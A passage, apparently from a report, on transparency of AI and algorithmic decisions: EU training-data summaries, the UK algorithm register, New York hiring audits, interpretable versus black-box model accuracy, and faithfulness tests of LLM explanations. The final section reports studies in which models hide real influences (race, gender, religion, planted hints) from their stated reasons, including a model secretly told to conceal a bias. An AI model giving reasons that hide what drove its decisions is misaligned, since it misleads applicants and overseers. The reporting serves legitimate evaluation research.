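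The two-point fall in the last row combines large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. These scores also depend on the changed indicators, so the best evidence of growing secrecy is specific information that companies have stopped publishing. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information for its 2025 model. Some companies have clearly become more secretive, but the fall from 58 to 41 is poor evidence that the whole industry has.

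### Summaries of training data

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training content, using an official template. According to the European Commission, summaries for models released before 2 August 2025 aren't due until 2 August 2027.

These summaries are meant to help people such as authors find out whether a company may have used their work. They do not explain decisions. If our lender used a general-purpose model to read bank statements, the applicant might learn from the summary that the model was trained on public websites, but she still wouldn't know why the lender refused her.

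The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked the summaries since they first appeared. In January 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit of the lab and Gahntz of Mozilla found only four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also cite press reports from that month in which Google and OpenAI said they were still working out what the law required. Mistral did not reply to the reporters.

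The number of published summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries and judged that 20 models still lacked one, which put coverage at 66% (39 of 59). By December, the lab's live tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, which put coverage at 63% (80 of 126). The number of summaries had doubled in four months, but coverage fell slightly because the number of missing summaries grew faster.

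Both percentages combine counts of documents with counts of models. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model family, counts as one document although it covers four models, while each model without a summary counts separately. The December total also includes summaries that aren't due until 2027, such as the one for Microsoft's 2023 model Phi-1. The list of missing summaries leaves out such older models, so coverage among models that already need a summary is probably a little below 63%.

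### What the grades measure

The lab gives each summary two grades. *Transparency* measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. *Usefulness* measures whether people can get hold of the summary and understand it well enough to act on it. By December it had graded 64 summaries:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
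| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

All the summaries that got an A for transparency come from smaller or publicly backed developers, such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

Blankvoort and colleagues built the grades from 242 small checks. For example, they split the official template's single field for the provider's name and contact details into two checks. An evaluator gives each check 1 point, half a point or nothing, and multiplies this score by a weight for the check's importance. The results are then averaged for each section of the template and for the whole summary.

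A poor grade doesn't necessarily mean a provider broke the law, because the method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory in order to reward companies that fill them in. A good grade can also require fairly little disclosure. The calculation excludes questions that don't apply, so Bria AI, which trained its model only on licensed data, had less to report than a company that had copied millions of websites.

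The arithmetic also casts doubt on individual grades. Blankvoort and colleagues say the overall score is the average of the section scores, but their published figures don't match. They give SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model, 86% for usefulness, although its section scores average 70%. Bielik, a Polish model, gets 71%, although its sections average 83%. Averaging the sections would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3. The large differences are more reliable. Apertus scored above 90% on both measures however one calculates it, and Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored below 40%.

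For these first grades, one person scored each summary and a second checked the result. They recorded no disagreements. For the transparency index, researchers scored independently and disagreed on about one score in ten. Two independent evaluators would probably have disagreed about some of the summaries too, since the checks include judgements such as whether a text is clear.

The lab's examples are more convincing than its percentages. Many companies report that they used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but most don't specify which version, so a website owner can't check whether that version contains her pages. In August no provider had named the individual websites it collected data from, although the template asks for them. In Phi-4's document, the response to a question about the use of public data is "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal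 information", which doesn't answer the question.

### One model or several

Coverage depends heavily on which models need their own summary, because the Commission's guidelines count a provider's models from the same large pre-training run as one model. In August the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that OpenAI may not need to publish a second summary if it developed Sol from Luna, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model needs its own summary, because companies rarely publish how their models are related.

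If half of the 20 models on the August list were derivatives already covered by existing summaries, coverage would rise from 66% to 80% (39 of 49) without any new summaries. The lab instead plans to count models like Luna and Sol separately, because both are leading models that pose systemic risks. This is not a strong reason, since the duty to publish a summary applies whether or not a model poses such risks. Whether the two models were trained on different data would matter more.

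The lab has a better argument against covering a broad family of models in one document. Google published single documents for groups such as the "Gemini Pro family", although the lab says the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often showed important differences. A rightsholder who reads a family summary can't tell which models were trained on her work.

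Before enforcement began, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might exploit this uncertainty by presenting a new version as an update to a model from before August 2025 to claim the later deadline. The lab's counts can't show whether any company has done this, because a missing summary might mean that the provider is in breach, that the model is a legitimate derivative, or that the summary exists but nobody has found it.

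Even a careful search can miss published documents. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the lab found some other companies' pages almost by accident. For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched for six companies' documents both by hand and with an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information that the manual search had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the manual search found information that the agent had missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so an expert still had to check its results.

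### Britain's register of government algorithms

Since November 2021, Britain has had an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body describes what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions about people. The completed records go into a public register. In 2020, an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who couldn't sit their exams because of the pandemic unfairly benefited those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that publishing information earlier could have reduced some of the harm in such cases.

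In January 2025, more than three years after the standard appeared, a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records. Reporting has since become mandatory for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. By April 2026 the register held 125 records.

The government promised to publish records for its departments' tools by the end of 2025, and according to the OECD article, it did. The promise covered only tools that fell under the standard and that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded public bodies attached to the departments. The government could therefore keep its promise without publishing records for tools that departments started using in April 2025 or older tools they had overlooked.

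Calculating what share of tools the 125 records cover requires knowing how many tools the government uses. The register would be 83% complete if it should list 150 tools, but 25% complete if it should list 500. A department that searches more thoroughly for its own algorithms might even appear to do worse, because it would find more tools without a record. To measure coverage, the government would need to publish the number of tools it has identified, including those it considers exempt and the reasons for exempting them.

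Someone who was refused a benefit can learn from a register entry that an algorithm may have played a part, which she might otherwise never find out. She would still need a decision explanation to learn what the algorithm did in her case. The number of records also doesn't show whether people like her can find and understand them. Testing that would require a reader test like the one for the lender's refusal letter.

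### New York's missing denominator

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish an annual audit of their automated hiring tools. An independent auditor has to check whether the tool favours applicants of a particular race or sex. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

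About 95% of the employers had no audit report, but the study can't show how many of them broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decision-making, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs does. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If only 20 of the 391 employers had tools that fell under the law, 18 reports would mean 90% coverage.

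The same freedom may affect which results employers publish. Nearly all the published audits met a common rule of thumb, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Most hiring tools may meet this standard, but an employer that gets a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished.

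Even official checks of the same employers can produce very different results. New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the findings in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

California's rules that apply from January 2027 could create a similar problem, because they also depend on how much of the decision humans make. A better rule would require every employer that uses a hiring tool to register it, even if the employer thinks it is exempt. Researchers could then count the exemptions and question the doubtful ones.

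### What companies tell regulators

A company can also publish very little and still give regulators everything they ask for. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

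These requests come before any formal investigation, so receiving one doesn't mean a company has broken the law. A company's answers could include the list of websites it left out of its public summary. A D+ from the AI Accountability Lab therefore shows that the public document is of little use, not that the company keeps poor records or has misled the regulator.

Omissions from public documents are equally hard to interpret. The lab noticed that xAI's summary for Grok doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data. This omission is worrying, but it doesn't show whether xAI removed the material.

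A high grade also does not prove that a document is true. The lab's transparency grade includes "correctness", but its evaluators worked from the summaries and had no general way to check them against the data a company had used. A provider could invent a detailed, consistent list of sources and still receive a good grade. Wan and colleagues likewise scored what companies disclosed, without auditing their computers or training data.

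Outsiders can check a few claims. If a company publishes the name of its crawler (the program that collects web pages) and the dates when it ran, a website owner can compare them with her server's records and could show that the crawler visited on a date the company left out. Some companies don't publish the crawler's name, and in August the lab gave Mistral as an example. Without the name, she can't make the comparison or instruct that crawler not to visit her site.

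## Model comparisons on whether explainability costs accuracy

A lender could avoid relying on approximate explanations of a black-box model by using only models that people can read. Researchers disagree about whether this would make the lender's decisions less accurate.

Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe two views on whether explainability reduces accuracy. One is that the two conflict, so the best predictions require a black-box model. For example, a complex model can capture interactions between features that a formula can't capture by only adding them up. The other view is that this trade-off is uncommon in practice.

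Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of the second view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because an interpretable model that is about as accurate often exists. Credit, benefits and much medical screening rely on tables with one row per person and one column per feature. This helps her case, because a feature such as income means something by itself, unlike a single pixel of a scan.

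### Many models can be almost equally accurate

Suppose 100 applicants have the same figures, and 85 of them will repay. Every model has to make the same prediction for all 100 because its inputs are the same. The most accurate prediction is that they will all repay, which is wrong for 15 of them. A model with 250 decision trees has no advantage over the scorecard here.

When the outcome depends heavily on things the data don't record, such as a future illness or divorce, many different models can get close to the best achievable accuracy. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts that the statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best one. Rudin argues that if this set is large,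 it probably includes a model that people can read.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues geometrically that if good models fill a large enough region of the space of possible models, that region is likely to contain a simpler function close to a complex one, much as a smooth curve can follow a jagged line. Noise also makes complex models do worse on new cases, which leads developers towards simpler ones.

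This makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), researchers have proved only in specific cases that noisy data tend to produce many models with nearly equal accuracy. "Simple" can also mean mathematically simple, such as a polynomial of lower degree, which an applicant might find unreadable. If the set includes every model within one percentage point of the best, the simple one may be a full point less accurate.

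Even when the simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying many different algorithms first. If they all score about the same, the search is probably worthwhile.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

The interpretable model that does best in most recent comparisons is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. Like the scorecard, it adds up one contribution per feature, but it learns a curve for each feature instead of a fixed weight. An extra 10,000 of income can therefore matter a lot to someone who earns 20,000 and hardly at all to someone who earns 200,000. It also learns contributions for a few pairs of features whose combination matters. For the loan example, it might look like this:

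Score = baseline + f(income) + g(debt ratio) + h(missed payments) + k(debt ratio, missed payments)

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the model learns the curves. The training software fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, then another using only the second, and cycles through all the features many times. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve, which the model can store as a lookup table. The software repeats this process on different samples of the data and averages the curves to make them more stable.

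For a yes-or-no outcome, the contributions are in *log-odds*, a scale that the model converts into a probability at the end. Our applicant's might be:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | +2.9 |
| Income of 40 | −0.1 |
| Debt ratio of 0.40 | −0.5 |
| One missed payment | −0.4 |
| That debt ratio together with a missed payment | −0.2 |
| **Total** | **+1.7** |

A total of 1.7 means an 85% chance of repaying. A lender that requires 90% needs a total of 2.2, so it refuses the applicant. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, and having no missed payments contributes 0, her total rises to 2.3 and the lender approves the loan. These contributions are the numbers the model adds up, so nobody has to estimate them.

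The −0.2 belongs to two features together, so a letter that gives one number per feature has to split it between them somehow. A model with forty curves and a dozen pairs would also be a lot to read, even though every number in it is exact.

### A heart disease study with a preset margin

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) compared an EBM with nine other models on data from a US health survey of 442,067 people. Just under 6% of them reported ever having been diagnosed with a heart attack, and the models had to identify these people from their other answers.

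The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model estimates a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than for a randomly chosen person who hasn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees | 0.8439 |
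| EBM | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression, which uses fixed weights like the scorecard | 0.8405 |

The EBM was 0.0009 behind CatBoost, so it would put about nine more pairs of people in every 10,000 in the wrong order. Before the test, the researchers had decided to accept a loss of up to 0.005, or 50 pairs. They then calculated the range in which the true difference between the EBM and each of the nine other models probably lay. Even the end of each range least favourable to the EBM was within the margin.

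The researchers chose the margin in advance, so they could not pick one to suit the result. But all ten models scored within 0.0045 of one another, a range narrower than the margin. The test shows that the EBM did about as well as the others, but it was very unlikely to find otherwise with a margin this wide.

The choice of features affected the scores far more than the choice of model. With two further features, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, every model scored about 0.89. People often have these because a doctor already suspects or has found heart disease, so including them makes the screening look better than it is. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst models.

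AUROC covers every possible cut-off, but a screening programme has to choose one. The researchers also ran the models on 430,755 people from the following year's survey, with cut-offs meant to catch at least 85% of past heart attacks. Per 100,000 people, the EBM would have found about 5 more of the 5,440 with a past heart attack than CatBoost, but wrongly flagged about 470 more people without one. Models whose AUROCs differ by much less than the margin can therefore still differ in accuracy by nearly half a percentage point. Some or all of the 470 extra false alarms may be due to chance, because the share of people without a past heart attack whom the EBM correctly cleared varied by more than that between training runs on the first survey.

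Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM to test explanation methods, because they could read each feature's exact overall importance directly from the model. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.87 with the true ranking after 500 samples. LIME's correlation levelled off at about 0.63, and on average only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. These results measure overall importance, so they don't show how often either method would give one person the wrong reasons for a decision.

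At the cut-off, the EBM identified 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but 75% of the women, and the gap was almost the same for XGBoost, another model built from many trees. The researchers could see how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking in the EBM, and they nearly closed the gap by editing those interactions and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for both models, so being able to read the EBM helped more with understanding the gap than with closing it.

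The survey covers people who survived a heart attack and knew about it. Predicting future heart attacks is a different task, and the models' accuracy might differ more on it.

### Where logistic regression falls far behind

Other comparisons have found much larger gaps. In *XNNTAB* (December 2025), Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert tested simple and black-box models on seven datasets. They measured performance with macro F1, which gives each category a score combining the share of its cases that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions for that category that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

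| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| High or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Customers about to leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the car ratings, XGBoost scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358. The low logistic regression score isn't strong evidence that explainability costs accuracy, because people can also follow a decision tree as long as it is small. The gap between XGBoost and the better of the two simple models is 0.015 for both credit and departing customers, and 0.028 for income. It is above 0.05 only for forests and gestures, which have little to do with decisions about people.

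The car ratings also come from a fixed set of rules, so the same inputs always give the same answer. With no noise to limit every model's accuracy, Rudin's argument gives little reason to expect a simple formula to match more complex models. Credit outcomes are much noisier, and with only 1,000 records in the credit data, a gap of 0.015 could easily be due to chance.

Elhadri and colleagues also built their own model, a neural network that ends in a weighted sum of learned features, which they describe with short rules. It came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven tasks. They call it fully interpretable, but they couldn't always find a rule for each feature, and credit decisions used 19 features on average, which would be too many to explain in a refusal letter.

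### Sixteen interpretable methods compared

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Nine methods predicted amounts, such as the size of a loss, and the other seven made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default.

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best at predicting both amounts and yes-or-no outcomes. For amounts, the other methods had a fairly clear order, and the characteristics of a dataset helped to predict which would do well. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM's lead was small, and most of the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. The size of the dataset, the number of features and the balance between outcomes did not reliably predict which method would do well, so a lender would have to try several on its own past loans.

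The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it can't measure any accuracy lost by using interpretable ones. CatBoost, for example, could be ten points more accurate than every method tested, and the benchmark wouldn't show it.

Billa and colleagues found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree method. Its trees were smaller but slightly less accurate. The more flexible methods, including EBMs, took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the simplest ones. The researchers call this an "interpretability tax".

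For most lenders, the extra computation needed to train an explainable model would be small. The researchers limited each final training run to five minutes on a single processor core, and a lender trains the model only when it builds a release, not for every application. Once in use, an explainable model can even be faster. In the heart disease study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

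### The newest black-box models

TabICL is a *tabular foundation model*. Developers train such models on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender then supplies its past cases with their outcomes, and the model predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training.

These models now lead TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating as new models appear. *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report from November, gives these ratings for classification, based on 38 datasets:

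| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| LimiX-2, the leading foundation model | 1929 |
| CatBoost | 1400 |
| EBM | 1302 |
| Linear model | 1070 |

Elo ratings treat each comparison of two models as a match. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win about 91% of the time, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026). By the same formula, the EBM should lose to CatBoost in 64% of matches and to LimiX-2 in 97%.

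These ratings count a win by 0.0001 as much as a win by 0.1, so they don't show how many decisions would change. TabArena measures the size of the gaps separately. On average, the best method for each dataset had 22% less error than the EBM, 19% less than CatBoost and 4% less than LimiX-2. The EBM is close to CatBoost, but the newest models are clearly ahead of both. But these percentages can make small differences look large. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.980, a model with 20% less error scores 0.984. Averages also hide which model suits a particular task, a problem that *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines.

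The heart disease study doesn't show that an EBM can match these newer models. Of the two foundation models in that study, TabICL has a TabArena rating of 1405, far below LimiX-2, and TabPFN v2 has a rating of 1279, slightly below the EBM.

For credit, the lead of complex models over interpretable ones looks smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, had the highest average AUROC at 0.764, and CatBoost had 0.750. On larger datasets cut down to 750 cases, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. A lender with few past loans might therefore gain something by switching from logistic regression to a foundation model, but almost nothing by switching to CatBoost. The study didn't include explainable boosting machines (EBMs),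 so it's unclear how much of the gap a better interpretable model would close.

TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. For a lender with 10,000 loans, that would mean about 142 unexpected defaults. Logistic regression's errors almost cancelled out across the datasets, leaving an average of 0.08 points. The bias doesn't change the order in which TabPFN-3 ranks applicants, and a lender can correct it afterwards. But if the lender approves everyone with an estimated repayment chance of at least 90% without correcting the bias, it will approve some people it meant to refuse.

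Foundation models may also become easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final step of such models with a weighted average of past outcomes. The modified models were about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could then see which past customers counted most towards a prediction. But the earlier steps, which determine how similar two customers are, remain opaque, and the lender couldn't show those customers' records to our applicant.

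### Simple models and understandable features

In a 2022 study of models for public policy, Andrew Bell and colleagues found that people did not always consider interpretable models more explainable than black-box ones. The study predates the newest models of both kinds, but a formula with three terms is still hard to follow if the reader doesn't know what the terms mean.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tried to deal with this by choosing features that people understand. They asked 54 people to rate features from two datasets, one used to predict whether customers will leave a phone company and the other to predict from medical data whether someone smokes. For each model, they took the ten features that predicted best and kept the five that people understood best. They compared the result with a model that used the five best predictors.

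Accuracy, averaged over the two possible outcomes, fell by 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points in three comparisons and rose by 0.2 in the fourth. In the smoking data, waist size and fasting blood sugar were among the features that replaced triglycerides and ALT, a liver enzyme. That change seems worth losing half a point or less of accuracy, at least if the explanation is for the person concerned and not for a doctor.

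Surprisingly, people rated "hearing (left)" the least understandable feature in the medical data, probably because they didn't know what its values meant. Explanations should therefore make values clear even when a feature's name is familiar. For example, a refusal letter that mentions a "debt ratio of 0.40" should explain that repayments take up 40% of income. Rossberg and colleagues haven't yet tested their explanations with readers, and some would need rewriting first, such as one that refers to a customer whose "contract category is not Month-to-month".

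### What half a percentage point means

If a black-box model is right 90% of the time and an interpretable one 89.5%, the interpretable model makes 500 more mistakes per 100,000 decisions. A lender should check that such a gap is real before acting on it, because with only 1,000 test cases, chance alone can move a measured accuracy of 90% by about two points in either direction.

The 500 is also a net figure. For example, the two models might disagree about 3,000 applicants, and switching to the black-box model might correct 1,750 of the interpretable model's mistakes but introduce 1,250 new ones.

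The kind of mistake matters as well. In the screening example, the extra mistakes were false alarms, which a further test could clear up. Missing 500 more heart attacks would be far worse, and explaining the decisions would not make up for it. A lender's extra mistakes could be bad loans, which cost it money, or refusals of people who would have repaid.

A better explanation can offset some wrong refusals if it helps people get them reversed, but probably not 500. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 of 100,000 applicants, 600 of them because of incorrect records. If exact explanations raised the share of those 600 who get their refusals reversed from 40% to 60%, 120 more people would get a reversal. Much of that improvement might come from listing the figures the lender used, which it can do with any model.

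Interpretable models have a bigger advantage when someone inspects the whole model. Suppose a lender's software records a blank income field as zero, and 1% of applicants leave it blank. Anyone looking at the income curve of an explainable boosting machine (EBM) might notice something odd at zero, and correcting the error could affect all of those applicants. An auditor can find the same error in a black-box model, but has to think to test for it.

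A reliable half-point advantage in accuracy is therefore a good reason to choose the black-box model when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and the person could do little with an explanation. Kidney matching is one such case, and the citizens' juries mentioned earlier also preferred accuracy there. The same advantage matters less in lending, because an applicant can correct her records or apply again, and the lender must be able to give her the real reasons for its decision.

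A lender that makes its decisions with the interpretable model could still run the more accurate black-box model in the background and send the cases where the two disagree to a loan officer. With the figures above, that would be 3,000 cases in 100,000. The officer would need to be right in more than 1,250 of them to do better than the interpretable model alone, and in more than 1,750 to do better than the black-box model.

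## Tests of explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, including opposite decisions about the same finances. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. The model rejected one version of an application, writing that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved another, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. The two versions differed only in a sentence about his religion, which neither explanation cited.

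Unlike the lender's scorecard, a language model has no short formula against which anyone can check its reasons, and a well-written reason isn't evidence of a faithful one. How far a reader can check the text depends on where it comes from:

- A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that did.
- An *after-the-fact reason* is what the model writes when someone asks it to justify an answer it has already given.
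- A *narrative* is a plain-language summary of feature attributions that other software has measured on a separate model, such as a lender's decision trees.

A reader can compare a narrative with the attributions it summarises, but other explanations written by language models usually come without attributions. Researchers can calculate SHAP values for a language model, but *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) points out that this takes many runs and therefore a lot of computation. Most tests therefore change the input and observe how the output changes.

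### Changing one line of a CV

Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview each applicant, and why. The model rejects an applicant whose CV lists a Georgetown University alumni network, giving the reason as "limited cloud experience". A tester changes "Georgetown" to "Howard", a historically Black university, and runs the CV again. The model now recommends an interview, giving the reason that "strong programming skills outweigh limited cloud experience", and neither reason mentions the university.

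One changed decision could be chance, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. The tester therefore runs 1,000 CVs in both versions:

- 940 get the same decision either way
- 50 get an interview only in the Howard version
- 10 get an interview only in the Georgetown version

If the university made no difference, the 60 changed decisions would split about evenly. A split of 50 to 10 is very unlikely to be chance, so the university does affect the decisions, and the Howard version raises the interview rate by 4 percentage points. The tester then reads the reasons given for the 60 changed decisions. If the reasons mention the university in only six pairs, the model's explanations usually leave out something that affects its decisions.

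Ten decisions changed in the opposite direction, so some of the 50 were probably random too. The employer therefore still can't tell a particular applicant that the university determined the decision in her case.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation *incomplete* if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites one that didn't. Swapping the university on a CV can reveal an incomplete explanation. To find an unsound one, the tester has to change the factor that the model cited. For example, if the model cited a lack of cloud experience, the tester could add that experience to the CV.

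*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. That is true, but an employer whose explanations fail the consistency test still knows not to rely on them.

### Hiring and loan decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran tests like this on 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed names to signal race and gender, and in some tests changed university affiliations instead. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This worked in simple prompts, but when the researchers added realistic details such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favoured Black over white applicants and women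 over men.

Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasons. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which writes a chain of thought. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender for 63 CVs, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of those cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for influences that models leave out of their explanations. They used one language model to suggest factors that might affect decisions, and software then created paired versions of 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They counted an influence as unmentioned if a model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women in hiring, and five had one in lending. The effects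 were mostly 3 to 5 points in hiring and 1.5 to 3 points in lending.

Two of the models also approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. An applicant told that she was refused because her income was too low would have no reason to suspect that her writing style might have affected the decision.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method caught 34 of 40 such cases and raised no false alarms in 40 cases where the model stated its bias openly.

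The method probably misses some misleading explanations, because it counts a factor as mentioned even if the model dismisses it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If they did affect the decision, this statement is more misleading than not mentioning them. Asking a model about its general policy is no more reliable. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), language models wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women.

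All these models are at least a year old, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. An employer can't assume that its own model has the same preferences, or that it has none.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many faithfulness tests use quiz questions because researchers can plant a hint and know what should appear in the reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. If a model switched to the hinted answer, an automated judge checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

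Anthropic researchers had run a similar test in 2025. Young recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young's own results were better. Over 41,832 runs, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best, and depended on the hint:

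| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| The model chose this answer before | 36% |

The professor example is a useful warning for employers. If a recruiter adds "I don't think she's right for us" to the prompt, the model may follow that opinion and present the rejection as its own assessment of the CV.

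DeepSeek-R1 also shows how much these rates depend on the test. It scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 75% in Young's, while Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the online version of the model may have changed. A vendor that advertises "75% faithful reasoning" should therefore say which hints it used and who judged the results. (Chua and Evans also found that an ordinary DeepSeek model, without the special training for reasoning, described the influence of a hint only 7% of the time.)

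The final answer shown to the user may reveal even less than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, Young found that 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, but part of the gap may arise because the prompt told them to select one answer and didn't ask them to justify it. Either way, an employer that stores only the final answer discards the more informative text.

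Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without them.

### Supplying what the model says is missing

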